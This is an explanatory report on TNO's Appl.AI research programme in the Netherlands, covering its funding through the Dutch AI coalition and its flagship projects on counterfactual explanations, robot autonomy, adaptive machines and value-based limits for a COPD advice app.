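# TNO's Appl.AI programme and its research on trustworthy and responsible AI

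## What is Appl.AI, and how is it tied to the Netherlands AI Coalition?

Appl.AI is the artificial intelligence (AI) research programme of TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. TNO is an independent public body that does applied research for government and industry, on subjects including asphalt, satellite communication and liver disease. A 1932 law established it, according to AI4Europe's *TNO*, a profile on a European AI platform. TNO describes the programme's aim as "human-centred AI that can be responsibly deployed to address societal challenges" in *Artificial intelligence*, an overview of its work in the field. The projects cover healthcare, mobility, cyber security, robotics and energy, as well as the laws and rules that organisations have to consider when they use AI.

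The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC) is a public-private partnership of companies, public authorities, research and teaching institutions and civil society organisations that want to speed up Dutch AI development. TNO was one of its founders, and in 2021 the coalition put government money into Appl.AI. TNO had written the plan for Appl.AI a year before the coalition's launch in October 2019, so the coalition did not create the programme.

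### A research programme inside TNO

TNO funds Appl.AI through its Exploratory Research Programme (ERP), formerly the Early Research Program, which supports early and risky research. Werkhoven (2018) wrote in *TNO Early Research Program Annual plan 2019* that clients, ministries and other stakeholders steer about 95% of TNO's research, and that TNO uses the remaining 5% to build and renew its own knowledge. An idea usually starts as a one-year "seed" project, in which researchers check whether it is feasible and look for partners. About half of the seeds become full programmes. Under the current rules, set out in TNO's *Exploratory Research Programmes*, full programmes run for two years and then compete for a two-year extension, which only the five strongest receive.

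Werkhoven's plan, dated 1 October 2018, already outlined the programme under the name Applied AI. Deep learning, the technique of training large layered networks on data, had produced systems that outdid people on narrow tasks, but these systems could not give feedback to their users and had no awareness of their own functioning. Werkhoven therefore concluded that AI for health, mobility and safety had to be controllable, explainable and responsible, with "responsible" meaning that it works within legal and ethical frameworks. In the plan, Werkhoven promised three results for 2019: a design for keeping systems under meaningful human control, a working prototype that gives people personal explanations by contrast (why this outcome and not that one), and a method for reducing discrimination in automated decisions without hiding how the model works. All these themes are still in the programme.

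Three years later, Lombaers and de Hair (2021), in *TNO Early Research Program Annual Plan 2022*, called Appl.AI the largest of TNO's early research programmes. It then had two "flagships", TNO's word for the large projects at the core of the programme, and several use cases in which researchers worked on specific problems. Lombaers and de Hair listed 2022 as the programme's last year and announced a large closing event for stakeholders. TNO instead started a second phase, from 2023 to 2026. It tends to present the two phases as one effort, as in its invitation to the *Appl.AI Splash Event 2025*, which looks back on "the past six years".

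TNO's annual reporting does not give a separate budget for Appl.AI. *ERP Annual Report 2025* (van den Broek and Passmann, 2026) puts the budget for the whole ERP portfolio at about 30 million euros, which in 2025 had to cover 23 full programmes and 12 seed projects. Split evenly over the full programmes alone, that would be about 1.3 million euros each. Appl.AI probably receives a good deal more, given its rank in 2021 and its current number of flagships, but this is an inference and the ranking is five years old. The report also lists 86 peer-reviewed publications and 16 first patent filings for the portfolio in 2025, again without a separate count for Appl.AI.

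### Programme lines and flagships

TNO divides the work into three programme lines. In the first, safe, autonomous systems in an open world, it develops software for vehicles and robots that have to cope with unpredictable surroundings. The second, responsible decision-making between humans and machines, covers explainable AI, the correct use of data, and settings in which people and AI systems can learn from each other. The third, AI systems engineering and lifecycle management, covers AI systems from design to retirement, including updates that may change how they behave.

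The research itself takes place in the flagships, of which there were six in 2025. Van den Broek and Passmann describe them as follows:

- FATE builds tools for AI advice that is fair, confidential and explainable, and that adapts to the individual user.
- GRAIL turns principles for responsible generative AI (systems that produce text or images) into practical tools and tests, including a test for bias in Dutch.
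- SNOW makes software modules that give robots autonomous abilities and that developers can combine and reuse on different machines.
- MMAIS develops ways to specify, build and monitor high-risk AI systems whose decisions are morally sensitive.
- SEAMLESS works on engineering methods for machines with AI inside them, from design and testing to fault diagnosis, with the car industry as a main audience.
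- AutoADAPT studies systems that adjust themselves while running, such as the battery management of an electric vehicle.

TNO's descriptions do not assign the flagships to programme lines, but the wording strongly suggests a line for two of them. Lombaers and de Hair described SNOW as research on autonomous systems that operate safely "in an open world", and the description of SEAMLESS uses terms from the line on systems engineering and lifecycle management. The other four are harder to place. One of them, AutoADAPT, began outside Appl.AI. In the 2022 plan it was a separate programme due to run until 2025, and TNO later brought it under the Appl.AI name.

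For all of this work, TNO promises to go beyond publications and generic tools and show that an application works in practice and "continues to work after learning and updates". This is a more demanding standard than a successful demonstration, and it is fair to judge the programme by it.

### Explainability, robustness and human oversight

Three ideas recur throughout the programme, and each has an ordinary meaning that is close enough to the technical one.

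Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why an AI system gave a particular output. Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to assess loan applications and rejects someone. The system is explainable to the extent that the applicant, or the employee serving them, can find out the deciding factor, such as a job contract that ends in four months, and not just a score of 38 out of 100.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working acceptably in conditions that differ from those its makers built or trained it for. A car that stays in its lane by following the white lines may do so perfectly for years, until snow covers them. A robust car would find another way to stay in its lane, or at least detect the problem in time and slow down. TNO raises the same concern about self-driving vehicles, which can handle common situations but may not function in unfamiliar ones.

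Human oversight means that people can follow what a system does, correct it and, if necessary, stop it. At its 2025 event, TNO presented an AI aid for officials who handle objections to traffic fines. If the software proposed a decision and an official had thirty seconds to approve it, the official would exercise hardly any oversight. Officials need time, information and the authority to say no. TNO often uses the stricter term "meaningful human control", meaning people's ability to correct a system's behaviour so that it matches their moral judgement.

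A system can have one of these qualities and lack the others. For example, the lane-keeping car could drive into the ditch even if it clearly reported that it steered left because it detected no line.

### The founding of the coalition

The coalition grew out of a smaller group, the Taskforce AI, which published the position paper "Algorithms that work for everyone" in July 2019. TNO was a member of the taskforce. The other members were the employers' organisations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, the recruitment technology firm Seedlink, Philips, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, IBM, and Dutch Digital Delta, the team that leads the country's innovation policy for information technology.

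NL AIC's *65 organizations are joining forces to put the Netherlands on the map* (2019) records that the taskforce launched the coalition on 8 October 2019 with more than 65 partners, among them Rabobank, the police and many small firms. By design, the cabinet presented its Strategic Action Plan for AI on the same day. NL AIC's *Actieagenda Nederlandse AI Coalitie*, the action agenda that accompanied the launch, assigned the coalition the activities that government and business do best together and left the rest to the cabinet's plan. In it, the coalition complained that Dutch AI projects were scattered, reused little of each other's work and had to rebuild the same foundations each time.

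The agenda named five "building blocks" that every sector would need: skilled people, research and innovation, data sharing, public acceptance and inclusion, and support for young companies. Its targets for the first three years were for participants to build and test ten AI applications, for Dutch institutions to employ 400 extra AI researchers, and for the Netherlands to host a European centre for AI research. The coalition had no laboratories of its own, so it needed research organisations to meet these targets.

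### The grant of 2021

The government had given the Netherlands AI Coalition 23.5 million euros, and on 14 April 2021 TNO announced that the coalition would invest part of it in Appl.AI. According to TNO's *Dutch AI Coalition invests in Appl.AI program* (2021), the money was an initial boost for research on AI applications over the following five years. Appl.AI had 15 use cases at the time, and the grant added five. TNO named three of the new ones: SELECTED, on the use of health data for personal care with attention to privacy; Skills Matching 2.0, on fair recruitment; and the AI Oversight Lab, on reliable algorithms for public organisations. TNO did not state how much the coalition contributed.

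The sum was probably not enough to fund the projects on its own. NL AIC writes in *TNO/Appl.AI*, a later description of the partnership, that its start-up money partly funded some of the joint projects. It also describes the programme's projects as jointly funded by the public and private sectors, with universities contributing knowledge.

Besides money, the partnership gave TNO's researchers access to the coalition's working groups, the regional AI hubs and contacts at the European level. These connections matter because the programme depends on outside organisations for data and real problems to work on. The coalition got running projects in sectors where it had promised results. Participating organisations gained access to knowledge and experience from all the programme's projects, not only their own. If this sharing worked as intended, it addressed the coalition's complaint about scattered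 effort rather well.

The tie between Appl.AI and the coalition was limited, however. Both organisations link the coalition's money to the use cases and not to the flagships, where most of the method development takes place. TNO also kept control of the programme. Lombaers and de Hair explain that TNO's science office and board of science directors review the early research programmes and shift resources between them. The coalition's agenda is consistent with this, since it leaves the content of the work in each sector to the participants.

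The grant is also weak evidence of the quality of the research. TNO had helped to found the coalition that awarded it, and did not explain in its announcement how the coalition chose the five projects or whether anyone outside would evaluate them. This is not improper, as coalitions of this type exist partly to channel money to their members, but it means that the coalition's support is evidence of shared goals and not an independent endorsement of TNO's methods.

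### From NL AIC to AIC4NL

The coalition also developed AiNed, a programme to help Dutch companies and public institutions adopt AI. NL AIC reports that the National Growth Fund, a government investment fund, allocated 204.5 million euros to AiNed, almost nine times the 23.5 million euro grant of which Appl.AI had received a part. AiNed is a separate programme with its own aims, so its budget should not be counted as funding for Appl.AI.

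The NL AIC, which co-financed Appl.AI's use cases in 2021, merged with AiNed on 1 January 2025 to form AI Coalitie 4 NL (AIC4NL). The Dutch trade publication Computable described AIC4NL as a union of hundreds of participants with seven regional AI hubs, labs for the ethical and legal side of AI, and a six-million-euro fund to help young AI companies grow.

TNO still works with the coalition's successor, AIC4NL, most visibly in Groningen. In October 2025, the city was announced as the site of the first Dutch "AI factory", a national centre that combines a supercomputer with expert help for organisations that want to develop AI. TNO lists the funders as the European supercomputing partnership EuroHPC, the regional investment programme Nij Begun and three Dutch ministries. A foundation leads the consortium, the computing cooperative SURF manages the machine, AIC4NL connects the factory with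 Dutch companies and institutions, and TNO supplies the expertise centre. TNO bases its claim to that role largely on GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that it helped build from scratch. The factory will not run commercial services. European calls and Dutch projects will each get half of the computing time.

This partnership is between the same two parties, but it is not a continuation of Appl.AI, whose future is less clear. Appl.AI's second phase runs to the end of 2026. On 11 May TNO held an afternoon event in Utrecht, *Appl.AI Splash*, where it offered to translate recent results to the needs of specific sectors. It has also scheduled a larger event, the TNO AI event 2026, at the Jaarbeurs in the same city. In a notice on a later version of its *Artificial intelligence* page, TNO invites visitors to see what "emerged from TNO's Applied AI programme" and to explore where AI can make an impact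 next. This wording suggests that the programme is wrapping up.

Neither the annual report for 2025 nor TNO's current list of exploratory programmes names a successor to Appl.AI. Two of the seven full programmes that started in 2026 are on related topics. SPARTA searches for hidden weaknesses in autonomous systems by simulating difficult situations, and Agile AI Anomaly Detection tries to spot faults in complex equipment with very little training data. Both grew out of their own seed projects, and van den Broek and Passmann present neither as a replacement for Appl.AI. Work can also continue after it leaves the ERP. Balanced Spatial Choices, a programme on the use of scarce land, left the portfolio in 2026 and continues across several TNO units, while TNO's quantum research has moved from the ERP into a more commercial setting. Appl.AI's flagships may well continue outside the ERP too, one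 by one and under other names.

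## How does the programme try to make AI explainable and robust?

Appl.AI's work on explanations centres on FATE, the flagship that builds tools for AI advice. FATE's main test case is type 2 diabetes. People can often delay or prevent the disease by changing how they live, so patients need to know what to change as well as whether their risk is high. In TNO's *AI in training* (2024), the systems biologist Jildau Bouwman recalls that doctors were less interested in the computer's analysis than in how the computer reached it, because they remain responsible for the decision.

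TNO's *AI model for personalised healthy lifestyle advice* (2024) describes how the planned assistant would work in four steps. First, the system builds a profile of the person, with data such as age, weight, physical activity, stress and exposure to fine dust. Second, it adds population data from hospitals, general practitioners and the national health institute RIVM. Third, it anonymises the data, corrects for groups that the data over- or under-represent, and estimates the person's risk of several diseases. Finally, it produces advice for the day, such as avoiding snacks after 2 p.m. and going for a run after work. TNO claims that its bias correction makes predictions much more accurate for certain groups, but gives no figures.

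### How a counterfactual explanation works

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. There are several ways to find one. In *Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations for Federated AI*, Berning, Dunning and colleagues (2026) search a dataset for the record closest to the person's own that has a different label.

In this invented example, a woman has a body mass index (BMI) of 31 and walks 4,000 steps a day, and a model labels her as high risk. The dataset contains four other people. To put BMI and steps on the same scale, the system counts a difference of 4 BMI points or 2,000 steps as one unit of distance, then adds up the differences.

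| Record | Sex | BMI | Steps per day | Model's label | Distance from the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Woman | 30 | 5,000 | High risk | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| B | Man | 31 | 4,400 | Low risk | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| C | Woman | 29 | 7,000 | Low risk | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |
| D | Woman | 24 | 6,000 | Low risk | 1.75 + 1.0 = 2.75 |

Record A has the same label as the patient, so it cannot show what would change the outcome. Record B is the closest one with a low-risk label, but the main difference is that it belongs to a man. FATE's researchers ran into this problem. Their model had learned that women are more susceptible to type 2 diabetes, and TNO reports that they had to keep it from advising a female patient to become a man. The search therefore has to skip records that differ in something the patient cannot change, which leaves record C. The explanation becomes: "If you had a BMI of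 29 and took 7,000 steps a day, the model would have rated your risk as low."

This explanation describes the model. The woman's real risk will fall only if weight and exercise cause the difference, and the model may have learned just a correlation. The recommended changes may also be larger than necessary. Perhaps 6,000 steps would have been enough to change the label, but nobody in the dataset had that combination of values.

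In 2022, de Boer, Vethman and colleagues applied FATE to Dutch court cases in *The FATE System Iterated*, where the system suggests older cases similar to a new one. Its explanations list the words that would have to be removed for a case to move to another topic, for instance from murder to manslaughter. Existing methods search for these words by testing changes one word at a time, which proved unworkable for judgments of up to tens of thousands of words. The researchers instead had experts mark the relevant passages, such as legal arguments, and searched only those.

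De Boer and colleagues also looked for bias in the court data. In the criminal cases of 2020, texts with relatively more male pronouns mentioned violence more often, a link that a language model could pick up. But when the researchers compared 100 violent cases with male defendants and 100 with female defendants, the average number of mentions of violence was nearly the same, at 5.02 and 5.21 respectively.

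### Explanations without exposing patients

In a real system, record C would be an actual person's data. A BMI and a step count hardly identify a person, but a record with age, postcode, medication and laboratory results might, and the explanation would reveal it to a stranger.

One solution is to use artificial records instead of real ones. In *Privacy-Preserving Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, Veugen, Kamphorst and Marcus generate artificial people who resemble the patient and have the model label them. They then use this labelled data to train a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The explanation consists of the questions that separate the patient's branch of the tree from the nearest branch with the other label. The patient also gets one of the artificial people as an example. Several parties run the procedure together, and none of them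 sees the model or its training data.

Veugen and colleagues tested this on a small neural network trained on the Iris dataset, a collection of flower measurements. With 50 artificial data points, the whole procedure took less than half a minute. The test shows that the idea works, but patient records are far messier than flower measurements. The method also protects the training data better than the patient's own data, which the computing parties can see. Its security depends on all parties following the agreed steps.

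Berning and colleagues deal with data that several organisations hold about the same people. Suppose one hospital knows every patient's BMI and another, which runs an exercise programme for the same patients, knows their step counts. Neither may send its records to the other. The distance in the table is a sum, so each hospital can compute its own part. For record C, the first hospital gets 0.5 and the second gets 1.5. They must then add the parts and find the smallest total without seeing each other's numbers.

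Berning and colleagues combine two techniques that make this possible. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces, such as 5 into 12 and −7, that reveal nothing until someone combines them. They report that the protection does not reduce accuracy, that combining datasets adds value in a realistic scenario, and that the method can handle thousands of records. That is enough for a pilot, but a large hospital has many more patients.

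They also state that the algorithm fully preserves the privacy of the records. But encrypting a search does not change what its answer reveals, so any such system still needs a rule for how much of the nearest record the patient may see. The method also does not suit two hospitals that hold the same type of data on different patients, a common situation that needs another design.

The paper was presented at the security conference SECRYPT 2026. Van den Broek and Passmann are probably referring to it in TNO's annual report for 2025, where they credit FATE with demonstrating "privacy-preserving counterfactuals over distributed data" without naming a publication. The paper's four authors all work at TNO. One of them, Thijs Veugen, leads a separate TNO programme on cryptography, which may have funded part of the research.

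According to TNO's *Working towards better risk prediction for cardiac patients through secure data collaboration* (2026), the hospital UMC Utrecht and the health insurer Zilveren Kruis are already trying out the underlying techniques by securely combining patient records with insurance claims to predict cardiovascular risk. TNO does not present the project as part of Appl.AI, and it concerns predictions, not explanations.

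The person who asks for an explanation needs protection too. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025), a University of Maryland study, describes a method that lets users retrieve the nearest counterfactual without revealing their own data to the institution. Users can also keep secret which features they regard as unchangeable. However, some versions of the method protect the institution's database less well than others.

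### Do explanations help the people who use them?

TNO tested this early on, with sobering results. In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments on advice about insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, a different disease from the one in FATE's main test case. Each experiment had 45 participants, split into three groups. One group received rules ("if the temperature had been above 30 degrees, the advice would have been a normal dose"). The second received examples of a similar past situation in which the same advice had proved correct and another in which different advice had. The third received the advice without explanation.

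The first experiment measured understanding. After 18 practice rounds, participants saw 30 new situations and had to predict the system's advice and pick the factor that decided it. Those who had seen rules were better at picking the factor than both other groups. Neither type of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the advice. Perceived understanding was also higher among participants who had seen rules than among those without explanations, but it did not correlate significantly with how well people did.

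In the second experiment, the system was wrong in a third of the cases. Participants discovered this during practice, when they were told after each decision whether it had been correct. Explanations did not lead to significantly more correct decisions, but they made people follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong. This effect was clear for the examples (p < 0.001) and borderline for the rules (p = 0.049). The researchers had excluded one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time, and this affected the result for the rules.

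This extra persuasion is useful if the system's advice is nearly always better than the patient's own judgement. At an accuracy of 67% it is a problem, especially because participants estimated the accuracy at about 75% on average. The finding is a concern for FATE because both of its privacy methods produce explanations much like those tested, namely rules and nearby examples.

The experiments were limited in that the participants were healthy volunteers who imagined being patients, and each group had only 15 people. The system was also fictitious, and the researchers wrote its explanations themselves. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the explanations fell short because they showed which factor mattered but not why, and several participants said they missed such a reason. TNO paid for the study through two early research projects, one on explainable AI and the other FATE itself, so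 the study is part of the flagship's work even though the acknowledgements do not mention Appl.AI.

Later work from outside TNO adds some detail to these results but does not overturn them. In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), 45 healthcare professionals used a dashboard that showed a patient's diabetes risk. Most preferred to combine several kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals. On one task all 45 gave the right answer, but 31% could not justify it sufficiently. Other researchers have also found that explanations can lead people to rely too much on AI.

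Studies in this field remain small. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) had 15 participants, who explored how changes in a sample patient's data affected the risk of diabetes and treated that risk as their own. Van der Waa and colleagues had recommended repeating their experiments with real patients. FATE's reported results for 2025 do not include such a test. This seems the most important gap in its work on explanations.

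### Robots in unfamiliar surroundings

FATE's methods and experiments have appeared in journals and conference proceedings. The evidence on robustness is weaker, because the results below for SNOW, SEAMLESS and AutoADAPT come from TNO's annual report, web pages and event texts, which describe demonstrations but give no measurements.

SNOW gives off-the-shelf robots the ability to act independently. TNO's *Stackable for robotics* describes a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that TNO equipped with a knowledge database, a planning module, navigation, a camera, a microphone, a sound sensor and a speaker. TNO expects the same modules to be useful for drones and vehicles.

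Chemical plant inspection illustrates how the system works. The people who now do this work risk toxic gas and explosions, as TNO's *Situational awareness in robot dogs* points out. The robot walks along the pipes and looks and listens for defects. Suppose its microphone picks up a hiss. The knowledge database may record that this pipe carries a flammable gas and that a hiss near a joint can mean a leak. The planning module then selects the next action, perhaps a closer look from another side, and the navigation module finds a route. If a parked truck blocks the way, the robot has to plan again.

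At some point a person has to take over part of the work. TNO's *Workshops*, the session descriptions for the 2025 event, lists "flexible delegation of tasks between human and robot" among SNOW's aims. In the example, the robot could keep watching the pipe while an operator decides whether to close it. The hiss and the truck are illustrations, but TNO has demonstrated the robot on pipeline inspections.

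TNO's *Safe autonomous systems in an open world* calls the approach "hybrid AI", a term that usually refers to combining models that learn from data with knowledge that people have written down. A learned model has little basis for handling a situation that did not occur in its training data, whereas a written rule about flammable gas still applies. The weakness of written rules is that somebody has to think of them first.

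Related research continues at the OpenBots Lab, which TNO runs with Delft University of Technology and the University of Amsterdam. ICAI's *OpenBots Lab* describes a project that combines planning by explicit rules with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The aim is for a robot to complete a task, such as guarding a perimeter, even when something unpredictable happens.

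Van den Broek and Passmann report that TNO evaluated SNOW's modules in 2025, but do not say how often the robots succeeded. TNO also entered a team in the ELROB robot trials, a tougher test scheduled for June 2026 in Thun, Switzerland. According to ELROB's *Team Information* (2026), the team planned to use a four-legged robot with an arm for search and rescue, reconnaissance of open terrain and detection of unexploded munitions. It also planned to add "modular AI" to existing robots, which sounds a lot like SNOW, although the entry does not use that name. The document describes only what the team wanted to validate, so it does not show how well the robots performed.

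### Machines that keep changing

A machine can also become unpredictable because its own software changes. Engineers normally test and approve a product, then maintain it on a schedule based on how earlier copies wore out. This only works if the product on the road behaves like the one they tested. SEAMLESS addresses cases where it does not. TNO explained for the workshop that adaptive AI "invalidates stability assumptions" and so hinders verification (checking that the system meets its specification), validation (checking that it does what its users need) and preventive maintenance.

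TNO's *Future-proof AI systems* argues that the reliability of an AI system today is a poor guide to how well it is prepared for the future. A carmaker might, for instance, test a lane-keeping system in 10,000 simulated situations in March, after which the system continues to learn on the road. By June it may steer better in rain and worse in tunnels, but the engineers cannot tell this from the March results. A mechanic who notices an odd steering correction may not know whether the cause is a worn part or something the software has learned.

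SEAMLESS therefore checks a machine throughout its life. During design, engineers analyse how an uncertain AI component affects everything connected to it. Verification and validation follow before release. Once the machine is in use, monitoring should reveal when its behaviour goes beyond what the tests covered, and diagnostic methods should help find the cause. Van den Broek and Passmann report that TNO demonstrated all these kinds of methods in 2025, validated the results with partners and showed them at major car industry events. They do not name the partners or report how many faults the methods caught.

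TNO also noted in the workshop description that the tools for checking AI-based machines will most likely contain AI too, and will therefore change as well. Engineers would then need a way to check these tools.

AutoADAPT produces the kind of machine that SEAMLESS warns about. Its example is an electric delivery truck whose control software is meant to save energy, extend battery life and keep operating costs down. These goals conflict, and the best compromise changes as the battery ages and the loads and routes vary. Fixed settings that suit a new truck may therefore work poorly five years later.

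The software first estimates what the battery can still do. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, which also incorporates known physics. The network can learn from a whole fleet, not just one truck. The software then plans a short way ahead with what appears to be a genetic algorithm, a method that generates many candidate plans, keeps the best and recombines them. Reinforcement learning supplies policies for the constraints the plan must stay within. According to the workshop description, the decisions should also be "risk-averse", so the software should presumably choose a slightly less efficient plan over one that might leave the truck stranded.

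In 2025 TNO combined these parts and demonstrated them on a real battery system connected to a simulation and the cloud. It also applied the approach to laser satellite communication. Van den Broek and Passmann state that the demonstrations confirmed the concept's potential and led to talks with industry about follow-up projects. They do not report how much energy or battery life the approach saved compared with ordinary control software, which a fleet owner would want to know. Testers would also need to check the limits the system has learned, and check them again whenever they change, whereas they can rely on fixed limits.

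### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can also cause such difficulties deliberately, for example by manipulating what a system perceives. At the 2025 event, TNO introduced TAISHA, the TNO AI Security Hazard Advisor, which helps experts identify AI-specific weaknesses in their applications. It is an advisory tool, so the experts still have to judge and fix what they find.

SPARTA, a separate four-year programme that TNO began in 2026, looks for weaknesses that nobody has identified yet. According to van den Broek and Passmann, it studies autonomous systems with several sensors. An example would be a vehicle that compares camera images with radar. Testing the camera software alone is not enough, because the radar may correct the camera's mistake or the combination may introduce a new one.

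SPARTA's researchers want to find such failures in a "differentiable" simulation, in which a computer can calculate how a small change in the scene affects the outcome. The computer can then adjust the scene step by step towards a failure, which is much faster than trying scenes at random. The scenes also have to remain meaningful, because engineers have little use for a failure that could never occur outside the simulation.

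## How are human values turned into limits on what an AI system does?

In the flagship MMAIS (Moral Models for AI Safety), TNO studies questions that no simulation can settle, such as how much pain a patient should bear before an app advises a visit to the doctor. MMAIS centres on the moral model, a machine-readable specification of values that an AI system uses to choose or limit its actions.

TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* explains the idea with a self-driving car. Engineers can easily program the car to respect the speed limit. It is harder to prepare it for an ambulance that can only get past if the car pulls over where stopping is illegal. Most human drivers would break the rule, because they care more about the purpose of traffic law than about its wording. TNO wants the car to weigh the two in a similar way, and divides the work into four steps:

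1. Value identification: researchers find out what people consider important in the situation, such as a clear road for the ambulance and the safety of cyclists.
2. Value specification: they translate this into behaviour, for instance that the car may stop on an empty cycle path but not on one in use.
3. Value implementation: engineers build the specified behaviour into the system.
4. Value alignment: people keep evaluating what the system does and adapt it when it departs from the moral standard, or when the standard itself changes.

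### Why TNO links this to human control

People usually keep control of a machine by approving its decisions, which is impossible when a decision takes half a second. For essential high-risk applications where people are too slow or have too little contact with the system, TNO (2022) proposed control by a "human before the loop", who gives the machine an adequate and legitimate moral code in advance. For example, a driver has no time to approve each swerve, so people would decide beforehand what a car may put at risk to avoid a collision.

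A code set in advance can still turn out to be wrong, and meaningful human control, as TNO defines it, depends on people being able to correct it. To do that, they need to know what went wrong, so TNO also wants the system to justify its actions by the values it follows. These justifications need testing too, because explanations made people in TNO's insulin experiments more likely to follow wrong advice.

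TNO also has a practical motive. Werkhoven, who outlined Appl.AI in 2018, told Computer Weekly that autonomous cars and weapons will not reach their full potential until their decisions take human ethical values into account.

### Ten values for a lung patient's app

The most detailed public account of the first two steps is *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* by Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025), all at TNO. Their case is Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with sudden flare-ups that can put patients in hospital. Aerial estimates the risk of a flare-up from a 12-item questionnaire and measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature, then gives advice ranging from breathing exercises to contacting a professional immediately.

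An app that decides when to refer patients to a doctor involves moral choices, whether or not its makers notice them. If it refers patients too readily, surgeries fill with people who could have stayed at home, but if it waits too long, patients suffer.

The researchers first spoke to a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two COPD patients. They turned these people's stories into three short scenarios about responsibility, which they discussed for two hours with three TNO colleagues. One participant said that "a COPD patient shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough". The group also argued about whether the app should recommend more visits to a smoker with worse symptoms than to a non-smoker who lives healthily and would like to see a doctor for support. One participant said that the app should not discriminate by lifestyle and that people have a right to keep their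 smoking private. Another replied that an app that ignored smoking would treat the symptoms but not the cause.

Participants found it hard to name values, so the facilitator and researchers often derived them from the participants' comments. The ten resulting values were trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition.

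### From a value to a piece of advice

"Well-being" is too vague for a computer to act on. Ziegfeld and colleagues therefore used the literature to break down three of the values (autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare) into contributors, which are measurable factors that affect how well a value is served. Pain and stress, for example, are contributors to well-being.

A pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD took part in a second workshop, which lasted two and a half hours. They chose the three contributors they considered most important and ranked them on a game board. The participants then placed coloured poker chips on a five-point scale for each contributor to show which advice was acceptable at each level: home care without medication, self-treatment with medication, or contacting a professional that day.

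The professionals immediately corrected the cards the researchers had prepared. Shortness of breath matters more than pain in COPD but was missing, so the professionals added a card for it and reused the scale for urgency.

They then agreed on how to combine the scales: the contributor that calls for the most cautious advice decides. If home care is 1, medication 2 and contacting a professional 3, the rule is

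advice = max(f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), f₃(x₃))

where x₁ is the patient's level on the first contributor and f₁(x₁) is the advice that the group attached to that level. The following scales are invented, with higher levels being worse.

| Contributor | Home care (1) | Medication (2) | Contact a professional (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Levels 4–5 |
| Lifestyle | Levels 1–4 | – | Level 5 |
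| Therapy adherence | Levels 1–3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Suppose a man of 68 reports shortness of breath at level 3, lifestyle at level 2 and adherence at level 2. The advice is max(2, 1, 1) = 2, so he should take his medication. Two days later his breathing worsens to level 4 and the result becomes max(3, 1, 1) = 3. An average would have given 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the advice would still have been medication because his healthy habits offset his worse breathing in the score. The group wanted to rule this out and preferred to be "on the safe side".

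The rule also saves work, because with three contributors at five levels each, the group only has to judge 15 levels instead of 125 combinations. But taking the maximum leaves out the relative weights that participants had shown by ranking the contributors and spacing them on the board. A smaller problem is that participants could use the chips to mark several options as acceptable at one level. The formula needs a single value there, so someone has to choose, perhaps by always taking the mildest acceptable option.

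It is also uncertain which contributors the formula should contain. Ziegfeld and colleagues first report the final three as shortness of breath, lifestyle and therapy adherence, but later write that the group left lifestyle out because it overlapped with adherence. On the invented scales, a heavy smoker at lifestyle level 5 would have to contact a professional every time, however well he could breathe, but he could stay at home if lifestyle were left out. The TNO staff in the first workshop had disagreed about this.

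### When the rule is too simple

In a harder case from an earlier pilot of the second workshop, participants thought that moderate pain (level 3) should normally lead to medication. But if the patient hardly ever took prescribed medicines (adherence level 5), they wanted the app to advise seeing a doctor, who could explain why the medicine mattered and find out what was stopping the patient.

Whether the maximum rule can reproduce this depends on the case of a patient who has no pain and does not take the medicines. The pilot group is not reported to have discussed such a patient.

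| Pain | Adherence | Advice the pilot group wanted | Rule, if level 5 adherence alone means a professional | Rule, if level 5 adherence alone means home care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good | Medication | Medication | Medication |
| 3 | Level 5 | Doctor | Doctor | Medication |
| 1 | Level 5 | Not reported | Doctor | Home care |

The rule works if the group thinks that anyone who ignores their prescriptions should see a professional. If the group would leave such a patient at home when they have no pain, the rule fails, and adjusting the scales cannot fix it. A maximum reaches 3 only if at least one contributor reaches 3 by itself, so either moderate pain alone or poor adherence alone would have to send every patient to the doctor. Otherwise, the app would tell a patient who does not take medicines to take medicine.

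The solution is an interaction term, an extra entry in the maximum that depends on both contributors. It equals 3 if pain is at level 3 or higher and adherence is at level 5, and 1 otherwise. An interaction term would also cover another example that Ziegfeld and colleagues raise, in which a lonely patient with moderate pain might need a doctor sooner than someone with family nearby.

Adding an entry can make the advice more cautious but never less cautious. The researchers suggest that during a pandemic, participants might want to send only patients with very severe shortness of breath to a doctor. To do that, someone has to change the scale itself, for instance by moving level 4 from "professional" to "medication".

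### Who decides what does not count?

The three professionals agreed that the app should not take a shortage of healthcare staff into account, because a shortage should not limit the care a patient receives. This is understandable from people who treat patients, but it fits poorly with the method, since pressure on healthcare was one of the three values they had come to specify. Combined with the maximum rule, it means that several factors in the app count towards referring a patient and none count against it.

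The agreement may be weaker than it sounds. Participants noted that shortages are uncommon in COPD care, and one said the situation would be entirely different for cancer, where medicines run short more often. Ziegfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the answers might change considerably if shortages arose, and recommend writing such assumptions down.

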